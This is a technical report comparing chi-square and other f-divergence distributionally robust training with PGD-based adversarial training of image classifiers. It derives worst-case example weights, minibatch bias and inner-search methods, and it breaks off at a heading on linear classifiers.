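# Chi-square and f-divergence robust training compared with adversarial training of classifiers

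## Two worst cases a classifier can be trained against

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as a species name for a photograph, or "tumor" or "no tumor" for a tissue slide. In supervised learning, developers fit the classifier to correctly labeled examples and then run it on unlabeled inputs. Training usually minimizes the average loss over the examples. This works well when later inputs resemble the examples, but it can fail badly when they don't.

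Two families of methods prepare for that failure by training the classifier to keep its loss low on the worst data that a stated limit permits. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with an f-divergence (the chi-square divergence is a common choice) finds the worst case by changing how much each training example counts. Adversarial training finds it by altering the inputs themselves, such as the pixels of a photograph.

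Both methods descend from older work on decisions under uncertainty. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann write in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that the field is usually traced to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues trace the f-divergence version for supervised learning to papers from 2005 and 2013. Adversarial training became practical when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a fast way to produce the altered inputs, which they described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

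### What ordinary training minimizes

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the classifier. A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on that example. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

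Nobody can compute the expected loss under the distribution $P$ that produced the examples, so the average serves as an estimate of it. Statisticians call this expected loss the risk, hence the name.

The natural loss for a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. It is a poor training target because a small change in the parameters usually changes no predicted labels. The loss therefore stays flat and then jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. Developers instead train with a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex substitute. The most common is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

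When a classifier is trained on cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss, two mistakes that count equally in the error rate can affect its parameters very differently. If a classifier with two labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, it errs, with a 0-1 loss of 1 and a cross-entropy of about 0.9. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, the 0-1 loss is still 1 but the cross-entropy is about 4.6. Hu and colleagues stress that classification differs in this way from ordinary regression, where the same loss, such as the squared error, can be used for both training and testing.

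### How deployment departs from training

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons ERM can perform poorly: the examples may be too few to represent $P$, they may contain errors, and the classifier may be used under a distribution other than $P$. The third is called distribution shift, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes DRO as a widely studied approach to it. Distribution shift covers very different events, and a single image classifier can illustrate two of them.

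Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies mainly on the background can therefore do well on average.

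Now suppose that a nature reserve installs this classifier near an inland nesting site, where a quarter of the photographs show waterbirds on land. The training data included every kind of image found there, but waterbirds on land made up only about 1.2% of the training set. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this change in proportions subpopulation shift in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts. One of their examples is a classifier of land use in satellite images, which has to do well in each region of the world although the training data cover the regions unequally. They distinguish subpopulation shift from the case in which the test data come from a source absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or camera trap.

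The other event leaves the mix alone and changes the inputs themselves. Someone takes a photograph of a duck and changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the direction of each change to raise the classifier's loss. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated one on GoogLeNet, a network trained on the image collection ImageNet. They changed each element of the input by 0.007, which on the network's scale matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network's label changed. Such inputs rarely arise on their own, so the danger comes from a person or program that looks for them.

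### One objective and two uncertainty sets

A single formula covers both events. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be an uncertainty set, that is, the set of test distributions from which the opponent may choose. DRO in its general form solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The order of the two operations matters because the opponent sees the developer's parameters $\theta$ before picking the distribution $Q$ in $\mathcal{U}$ with the highest expected loss (the "sup", or least upper bound). The developer wants the parameters that make this highest loss, the robust risk, as small as possible. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution, the opponent has no choice and the formula reduces to ordinary training. If $\mathcal{U}$ is larger, the expected loss under any distribution in the set is at most the robust risk. This bound does not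 cover distributions outside the set, so its usefulness depends mostly on which distributions the set contains.

**Reweighting.** f-divergence DRO fills the set with distributions that are close to $P$ in a particular sense. The f-divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The ratio $dQ/dP$ tells how many times likelier an example is under $Q$ than under $P$. Where the two distributions agree it equals 1 and adds nothing. Its average under $P$ is always 1, and from this and the convexity of $f$ it follows that the divergence is never negative. The choice $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, the average squared departure of the ratio from 1. The uncertainty set is then a ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$:

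$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q \ll P : D_f(Q\,\|\,P) \le \rho\,\}.$$

The notation $Q \ll P$ means that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, so any event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. In practice, the $n$ training examples take the place of $P$. The opponent can then move some or all of the probability from one example to others, but cannot add an example that the training set lacks.

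The reserve example shows how large $\rho$ must be to include a given shift. To raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 25%, the opponent must multiply the weight of those 56 images by about 21 and the weight of all the others by about 0.76. The chi-square divergence of the new mix from the old is about 4.9. If the share rose only to 5%, the divergence would be about 0.13. A ball of radius 1 would include the shift to 5% but not the reserve's shift to 25%.

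Papers differ in how they scale the chi-square divergence and how they set the radius of the ball. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put a factor of 1/2 in front of the divergence. This report omits that factor, so the same ball has twice their radius here. Duchi and Namkoong also point out that the radius has two uses. Some authors shrink it in proportion to $1/n$ as the training set size $n$ grows, to guard against sampling error when the true distribution stays the same. Others keep it fixed to guard against a change in the distribution itself, which is the relevant use in a comparison with adversarial training.

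**Altering inputs.** Adversarial training keeps the weight of every example and gives the opponent the inputs instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to one input, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The usual norm for images is the max norm, $\ell_\infty$, which lets every pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues want the permitted changes to capture which images look alike to a person, and they treat the max norm as a workable approximation. The label $y$ stays the same because slightly altering the pixels in an image of a duck does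 not change what it shows.

This formula takes the maximum inside the average, whereas the general objective takes it outside. The two are equal when $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all distributions that result from moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ while keeping its label and weight fixed. The limit applies to each input separately, so changing one photograph doesn't restrict how much the opponent can change another, and the worst distribution combines the worst change to each input. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, also start from the general objective, but with a set based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

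The radius $\rho$ limits the total change to the distribution, and the opponent may use nearly all of it on a few dozen images. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the change to each image separately, in units of pixel brightness. Neither can be converted into the other, so saying that one method was run at a "stronger" setting than the other has no obvious meaning.

A group $g$, as in the reserve example, is a part of the population with its own distribution $P_g$, and the training distribution is a mixture of these group distributions. In Waterbirds, the label and the background together define four groups. Hu and colleagues, who call groups latent categories, state the assumption that the groups' shares change while the distribution within each group stays the same. A developer who can name the groups in advance can use all mixtures of them as the uncertainty set. The worst mixture then puts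 all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, and minimizing that loss is called group DRO.

An f-divergence ball doesn't require the groups to be named. That is much of its appeal to Duchi and Namkoong, who have in mind subgroups that nobody has recorded, such as speakers with a minority accent. But the ball also includes distributions that no change in the groups' shares could produce, because the opponent can give some images within a group more weight than others.

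### Three things that "robust" can mean

Writers often use "robust" without saying whether they mean protection against a changed mix of cases or against altered inputs. A third usage, older than both, concerns errors in the training data. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that reach sound decisions even when the data contain outliers.

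Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, sort these usages by whether the problem arises before or after training. A changed mix and an altered input both arise after training, so the developer moves first and has to prepare for the worst case, which gives the min-max form above. Corruption of the training data happens before training, so the developer moves second, knows that the data are flawed, and can try to undo the damage. This leads to a min-min form, in which the developer considers the clean datasets that could plausibly lie behind the corrupted one and chooses the one that the model fits best. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) makes the same distinction and assigns DRO to errors that arise after the decision.

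Robust statistics and f-divergence DRO can call for opposite treatment of the same example, so a method can be robust in one sense and fragile in another. Suppose someone mislabels a clear photograph of a gull as "landbird". A good classifier has a high loss on that example. In robust statistics, the high loss is a sign that the example is bad, so it gets less weight, whereas the opponent in f-divergence DRO gives it more weight because its loss is high.

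The OECD's AI Policy Navigator summarizes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the United States standards institute. The taxonomy makes a related distinction between evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model, and poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Adversarial training, as the term is used here, defends against evasion.

Setting aside corrupted data, a classifier can be trained against a changed mix of cases, in which rare cases become common, or against altered inputs. Does training against one also protect against the other? It might to some extent, because a photograph the classifier already handles poorly may also be one that a tiny alteration would push across the decision boundary. However, Koh and colleagues warn more generally that robustness to one shift need not transfer to another.

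## How f-divergence training reweights the examples

Whether protection against a changed mix of examples carries over to altered inputs depends on what each kind of training does to the examples. f-divergence DRO changes only their weights, which can be calculated from the losses with a short formula for the common divergences.

### From distributions to weights

Since the opponent cannot add examples, a list of $n$ numbers describes its distribution $Q$ completely. Let $r_i$ be the ratio $dQ/dP$ at example $i$, and write $\ell_i$ for the loss $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$. Each example has probability $1/n$ under the training distribution and $r_i/n$ under $Q$, so the robust risk is

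$$\max_{r}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i \ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i = 1,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i) \le \rho.$$

Hu and colleagues treat $r_i$ as the weight that the adversary puts on the loss of one example. A weight of 2 has the same effect as a second copy of the example, and a weight of 0 removes it. The weights are nonnegative and average 1, which makes $Q$ a probability distribution, and the limit on the average of $f(r_i)$ keeps $Q$ inside the ball.

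Inputs and labels affect the weights only through the losses. A rare photograph of a waterbird on land gets the same weight as a mislabeled photograph of a landbird if the classifier has the same loss on both.

### Chi-square weights are linear in the loss

For the chi-square divergence, the best weights follow from a few lines of algebra, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, set out. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss and $s^2$ the variance of the losses over the training set. Since the weights average 1, the departures $r_i - 1$ average zero, and subtracting $\bar\ell$ from every loss does not change their product on average:

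$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\,\ell_i = \bar\ell + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell) \;\le\; \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho}\, s.$$

The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality: the average product of two lists is at most the product of their root mean squares. The root mean square of the $r_i - 1$ is at most $\sqrt\rho$, because that is exactly what the chi-square ball requires, and the root mean square of the $\ell_i - \bar\ell$ is $s$. The two sides are equal when the departures are proportional to the centered losses, which gives

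$$r_i = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s}.$$

An example with an average loss keeps its weight of 1. Each standard deviation above the average adds $\sqrt\rho$ to the weight, and each one below subtracts the same amount. The robust risk is then the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the loss.

Four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 have a mean loss of 0.5, a variance of 0.275 and a standard deviation of about 0.52. With a radius of 0.25, their weights are about 0.62, 0.71, 0.81 and 1.86, and the objective rises from 0.50 to about 0.76. The hardest example has 46% of the total weight instead of 25%.

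The formula is exact only while every weight stays at or above zero. The example with the smallest loss reaches zero first, so the condition is

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{(\bar\ell - \ell_{\min})^2}.$$

In the example, the limit is $0.275/0.16$, or about 1.72. At a radius of 2, the formula would give the easiest example a weight of about −0.08. The true worst-case weighting instead gives that example zero weight and divides all the weight among the other three. Once the radius reaches $n-1$, here 3, the ball contains every possible reweighting, and the robust risk is the largest loss.

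When the condition fails, the formula still gives an upper bound on the robust risk. Duchi and Namkoong prove in the same 2016 paper that $\bar\ell + \sqrt\rho\, s$ exceeds the true robust risk by at most $\rho$ times the range of the losses, so the two are nearly equal when the radius is small.

The zero floor on the weights also keeps the robust risk convex in $\theta$ whenever the loss is, because the risk is then a maximum of convex functions. The variance formula it resembles, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, is generally not convex even when the loss is, because it can give easy examples negative weight. Raising the lowest loss can then lower the objective, by reducing the standard deviation term more than it raises the mean. Duchi and Namkoong present the robust risk mainly as a way to penalize variance without losing convexity.

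### Kullback-Leibler weights are exponential in the loss

The weights for the Kullback-Leibler divergence are easiest to state when the opponent pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence instead of facing a fixed limit. The objective is then the largest value of the expected loss minus $\lambda D_f(Q\|P)$, and the best weights are

$$r_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}.$$

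This is the softmax function multiplied by $n$. The ball version has weights of the same form, with $\lambda$ set so that the divergence equals the radius. No weight reaches zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the four losses above get weights of about 0.57, 0.63, 0.70 and 2.10, which corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 0.17.

| Opponent | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 1.4 | Expected loss |
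|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.86 | 0.76 |
| Chi-square, radius 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 3.44 | 1.24 |
| Kullback-Leibler, price 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.83 |

Linear and exponential weights are similar on such mild losses but differ on confident mistakes. Under cross-entropy with $\lambda = 1$, the exponential weight is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. An example with $p = 0.01$ then counts 40 times as much as one with $p = 0.4$. If the weights are instead proportional to the loss, as they can be under the chi-square divergence, the ratio is about 5.

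### The dual and its cutoff

When some weights reach zero, the variance formula no longer gives the answer, but a dual problem does. It replaces the maximum over $n$ weights with a minimum over two numbers. Take any $\lambda \ge 0$ and any $\eta$. For weights that satisfy the constraints, adding $\lambda$ times the unused divergence and $\eta$ times $1 - \frac1n\sum r_i$ cannot lower the objective, since the former is at least zero and the latter is exactly zero. Hence

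$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_i \big[r_i(\ell_i-\eta) - \lambda f(r_i)\big] + \lambda\rho + \eta.$$

Each bracket on the right now involves a single weight, so we can maximize each one separately. Its largest value is $\lambda f^*\big((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(u) = \sup_{t\ge0}\{ut - f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Every choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ thus gives an upper bound on the robust risk. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) recall Alexander Shapiro's result that the smallest of these bounds equals the robust risk.

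For the chi-square divergence one can solve for $\lambda$ by hand, which leaves a minimum over $\eta$ alone:

$$\min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\,\eta + \sqrt{1+\rho}\;\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}, \qquad r_i = \frac{(\ell_i-\eta)_+}{\frac1n\sum_j(\ell_j-\eta)_+}.$$

Here $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise, and the weights are evaluated at the best $\eta$. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives both formulas, with $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ in place of $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ because its definition of the divergence includes a factor of 1/2.

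Examples with a loss below the cutoff $\eta$ get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. In the four-loss example, the best cutoff at radius 0.25 is about −0.55, below every loss, so all four examples get weight and the variance formula holds. At radius 2, the best cutoff is about 0.15, between the two lowest losses, so the example with the lowest loss gets no weight.

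### The Cressie-Read family

Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler are two members of a family of divergences named after Noel Cressie and Timothy Read. A number $k$, the order, indexes the family:

$$f_k(t) = \frac{2\,(t^k - kt + k - 1)}{k(k-1)}.$$

The factor 2 is there so that $k=2$ gives $(t-1)^2$. Most papers leave it out, which halves the divergence. As $k$ approaches 1 the formula approaches twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For $k>1$, in this scaling, the dual that Duchi and Namkoong derive reads

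$$\min_\eta\;\Big\{\,\eta + \Big(1+\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}\rho\Big)^{1/k}\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^{k_*}\Big)^{1/k_*}\Big\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

The corresponding weights are proportional to $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^{1/(k-1)}$. At $k=2$ the weight grows linearly with the excess of the loss over the cutoff $\eta$. At $k=1.5$ it grows with the square of the excess, so the hardest examples dominate, and at $k=4$ it grows only with the cube root. In the limit of large $k$, all examples above the cutoff have the same weight, and the objective becomes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a worst-off fraction of the population.

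A low order $k$ gives more protection against extreme reweighting but requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong show that the trained model's robust risk approaches the best possible value at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$ and $n^{-1/k_*}$ for smaller $k$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method does better in the worst case. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many examples at $k=2$ and about eight times as many at $k=1.5$.

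They also compared the orders 1.5, 2 and 4 in a simulation. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points, with 10% of the labels flipped, and then rotated the rule that assigns labels in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the order 1.5 had the lowest under large rotations. All three orders had the same nominal radius, but they note that the ball grows as $k$ falls, so the comparison is partly between balls of different sizes. The simulation also measured the hinge loss, a surrogate, so it doesn't show how many labels the classifiers got wrong.

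### Choosing the radius

When the radius serves only to guard against sampling error, the variance formula has a familiar meaning. The average loss over $n$ examples misses the expected loss by an amount of the order of $s/\sqrt n$. If the developer sets $\rho = c/n$, the variance formula becomes

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{c}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $c = 2.7$, this is the usual one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the expected loss of a fixed classifier. Namkoong and Duchi (2016) designed the training problem in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* to yield calibrated confidence intervals of this kind.

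Minimizing such an upper limit favors classifiers whose losses vary little, since the data give a more precise estimate of their expected loss. This can beat ERM on unshifted data. In their paper on variance, Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem in which the error of the robust solution falls roughly as $(\log n)/n$, while that of ERM falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. They also note a drawback of the penalty, which adds a bias in classical problems where ERM is already the most efficient estimator.

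None of this guards against a real change in the mix of examples. For the 4,795 images of Waterbirds, $c=2.7$ gives a radius of about 0.0006, but the shift to 25% waterbirds on land at the nature reserve needs a radius of about 4.9. The largest weight a single example can get within a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ is $1+\sqrt{\rho(n-1)}$, as long as $\rho$ does not exceed $n-1$. With the shrinking radius, this maximum stays at or below about 2.6 however large the dataset, whereas a fixed radius of 1 would allow a weight of about 70 for one photograph in Waterbirds.

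Theory gives little guidance on choosing a fixed radius. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of $f$ and $\rho$ an open question and offer two heuristics. The first sorts the training data by the value to predict, splits them into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each group, and picks the $f$ and $\rho$ with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second tunes $f$ and $\rho$ on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. Both worked well in their simulations, but each relies on a guess about the unknown shift, and the only formal guarantee is still the one for distributions inside the ball.

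Some developers tune the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ instead of a radius. Levy and colleagues recommend this because developers rarely know the right radius in advance. But the two versions behave differently as training proceeds. Suppose that training divides all four losses in the example by ten. Under a chi-square ball the weights stay the same, because they depend only on how many standard deviations each loss lies from the mean. Under a Kullback-Leibler penalty with $\lambda = 1$, the largest weight drops from 2.10 to 1.09, and training is almost ERM again. If a network can drive all its losses close to zero, the weights therefore approach equality under a fixed $\lambda$ but not under a fixed radius.

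### Computing the weights and the gradient

Given the current losses, the computer finds the chi-square weights by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the answer. As long as the radius is below the point where only the hardest examples remain, the best cutoff satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2 = (1+\rho)\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big)^2.$$

In the four-loss example with radius 0.25, the left side must be 1.25 times the squared average on the right. A cutoff of 0 gives a ratio of 2.1, which is too high, and a cutoff of −1 gives 1.12, which is too low. The midpoint, −0.5, gives 1.275, which is slightly too high, so the search continues between −1 and −0.5 and approaches −0.55. Each trial takes one pass over the list of losses, which takes little computation compared with running a large network to get them.

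The gradient looks as if it should be harder, because a change in $\theta$ changes the losses and hence the weights. Danskin's theorem removes the difficulty. At the opponent's optimum, a small permitted change in the weights has no first-order effect on the objective, so one can hold the weights fixed while differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta\,(\text{robust risk}) = \frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i.$$

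This requires the best weights to be unique. Duchi and Namkoong note that for the Cressie-Read divergences, they are unique unless all the losses are equal. A training step therefore differs from an ordinary one only in the factors $r_i$. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, repeated steps lead to the smallest robust risk. For a neural network, the inner problem is just as easy, but training may end at a point that doesn't minimize the robust risk.

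### Why small batches underestimate the risk

Computing every loss before each training step is too slow for large datasets. Ordinary training instead uses a minibatch, a small random sample whose average gradient equals the full gradient in expectation. This equality does not hold for the robust risk, because each example's weight depends on all the other losses.

The four losses illustrate the problem. If we draw two of the four examples at random and compute the chi-square robust risk within the pair, again with radius 0.25, the average over the six possible pairs is about 0.67, while the robust risk of the full set is 0.76. Half of the pairs do not contain the hard example, so the opponent can only shift weight between two easy ones.

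Levy and colleagues prove that the minibatch value is, on average, at most the true robust risk. With batches of size $m$, the gap for a chi-square ball is at most of the order of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)(\log m)/m}$. When a chi-square penalty replaces the ball, the gap shrinks faster, as $1/m$. With the penalty, the variance of the gradient also falls as the batch grows, but for the ball there are problems at any batch size where it does not, because the gradient can depend heavily on whether the batch includes a few very hard examples.

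In practice the bias did much less harm than these bounds allow. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet and a mix of handwritten and typed digits. Training came close to the best robust risk with nearly every batch size above 10, except with the chi-square ball on the digits. Getting within 2% of the optimum on ImageNet took 27 to 36 times as much computation with the full dataset as with batches of 50 to 5,000. With a chi-square penalty, it took about 380 minutes with the full dataset and about 17 with batches of 5,000. These problems were convex, so the results do not establish how much the bias matters when the whole network is trained.

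Evaluation is also harder because the weights depend on the whole batch. Held-out data gets new weights, so the robust risk there differs from the training value because both the examples and the weights have changed. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, bound the expected gap by a product of two factors. One measures how much the classifier's predictions reveal about which examples it trained on, and the other measures how much the robust risk can change when the examples change. Their bound covers the Cressie-Read family for $k>1$.

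### Methods that correct or avoid the bias

One way to avoid biased gradients is to optimize the dual, which is an ordinary average over examples for fixed $\lambda$ and $\eta$. A developer can then run stochastic gradient descent on $\theta$ and the dual variables together. This works when $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight. When the divergence is instead constrained to a ball, $\lambda$ becomes a variable that appears in a denominator, and the gradients can grow without bound as it approaches zero. Levy and colleagues report that Namkoong and Duchi found that this method failed to converge in practice.

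Namkoong and Duchi therefore keep the weights as explicit variables. After each sampled example, their algorithm takes a small step in $\theta$ to lower the loss and a small step in the weights to raise it. They report that, with suitable data structures, the computation per step grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The method suits the shrinking radius they had in mind. According to Levy and colleagues, the bound on the number of steps grows with $\rho n$, so for a fixed radius of 1 or more it is worse than the bound for training that uses the full dataset at every step.

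Levy and colleagues propose a different correction, multilevel Monte Carlo, which usually draws a small batch and occasionally a large one. It estimates the bias due to batch size by comparing the gradient from the whole batch with the average of the gradients from its two halves, then divides the difference by the probability of drawing a batch of that size. On average the result equals the gradient from a very large batch, but the expected number of examples grows only logarithmically with that batch's size. For CVaR and for a chi-square penalty, this gives the best possible guarantee up to logarithmic factors. For the chi-square ball the estimate can be too noisy, so they solve the penalized version and search for the right $\lambda$. In their experiments, the added noise made multilevel Monte Carlo slower than plain minibatches of a well-chosen size.

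For deep networks, *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) samples hard examples more often instead of giving them larger weights in the gradient. The algorithm stores the last known loss of every training example. Before each step, it applies the softmax formula to the stored losses and draws the batch with those probabilities. It then updates the stored losses of the drawn examples. The method requires one extra softmax per step and storage for $n$ losses.

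The stored losses are out of date because the parameters have changed since the algorithm last saw most of the examples. An optional correction multiplies each example's gradient by $\exp(\Delta/\lambda)$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the example's loss since it was stored, and clips this factor to keep training stable. Fidon and colleagues prove that the method without this correction reaches a point where the gradient of the robust risk is small, if the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough. They also show that when the loss of one example falls, the chance of drawing any other example never falls. The algorithm therefore keeps returning to easy examples and refreshes their stored losses.

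Newer work tries to bring such guarantees closer to how developers train networks. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) uses an optimizer with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, and updates the weights alongside the parameters. Its convergence bound is looser when the current weights are further from the best ones. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) applies a general method for reducing noise in stochastic gradients to f-divergence DRO, among other problems. Unlike the theory of Levy and colleagues, it does not require the loss to be convex in $\theta$, a condition that neural networks violate.

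## How adversarial training moves the inputs, and which shifts each method covers

In f-divergence DRO, a short formula gives the worst-case weights from the losses alone. Adversarial training requires finding the worst version of each input within the budget $\epsilon$. For a neural network, no formula gives this input, so training relies on a search.

### Searching for the worst version of an input

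The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$, which tells how fast the loss changes with each pixel. If the loss were linear in the input, a change $\delta$ would add $\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$ to it. Under a max-norm budget, the best change would then spend the full budget on every pixel, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative:

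$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the GoogLeNet photograph. It takes one gradient per input.

A network's loss is not linear over the whole permitted region, so the gradient at the original input may be a poor guide a little further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each:

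$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm, the projection clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 105 and the gradient stays positive, steps of size 2 take it to 107 and then to 108, where clipping keeps it. The steps increase the loss, and the "descent" in the method's name refers to descent on the negative of the loss.

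Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point in the permitted region. For CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small color images in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3.

After the search, the developer takes an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$ using the altered inputs. Danskin's theorem is the basis for holding these inputs fixed during differentiation, as it was for the weights in f-divergence DRO. Its conditions do not quite hold, since PGD finds only approximate maxima and many networks contain ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues nonetheless found that the loss on altered inputs fell steadily during training. The main drawback is the extra computation. Each inner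 step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with seven inner steps takes roughly eight times as much.

### How far to trust the search

PGD could stop at a local maximum well below the true one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. A rare, much higher maximum could still exist. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

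The robust accuracy that an attack measures is an upper bound, because a better attack might find more errors. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it fell from 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD to 45.8% under 20. For their MNIST network, it fell from 93.2% under 40 steps to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. PGD can also miss errors when a network's gradients are uninformative. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) gives this as the reason for testing with AutoAttack, which tries several different attacks.

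A weak search does more harm in training than in testing. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method at a large budget, it learned to handle the narrow set of altered inputs that this method produces but had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Even their wide CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on unaltered images after adversarial training, at 87.3% compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

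### An exact answer for linear classifiers

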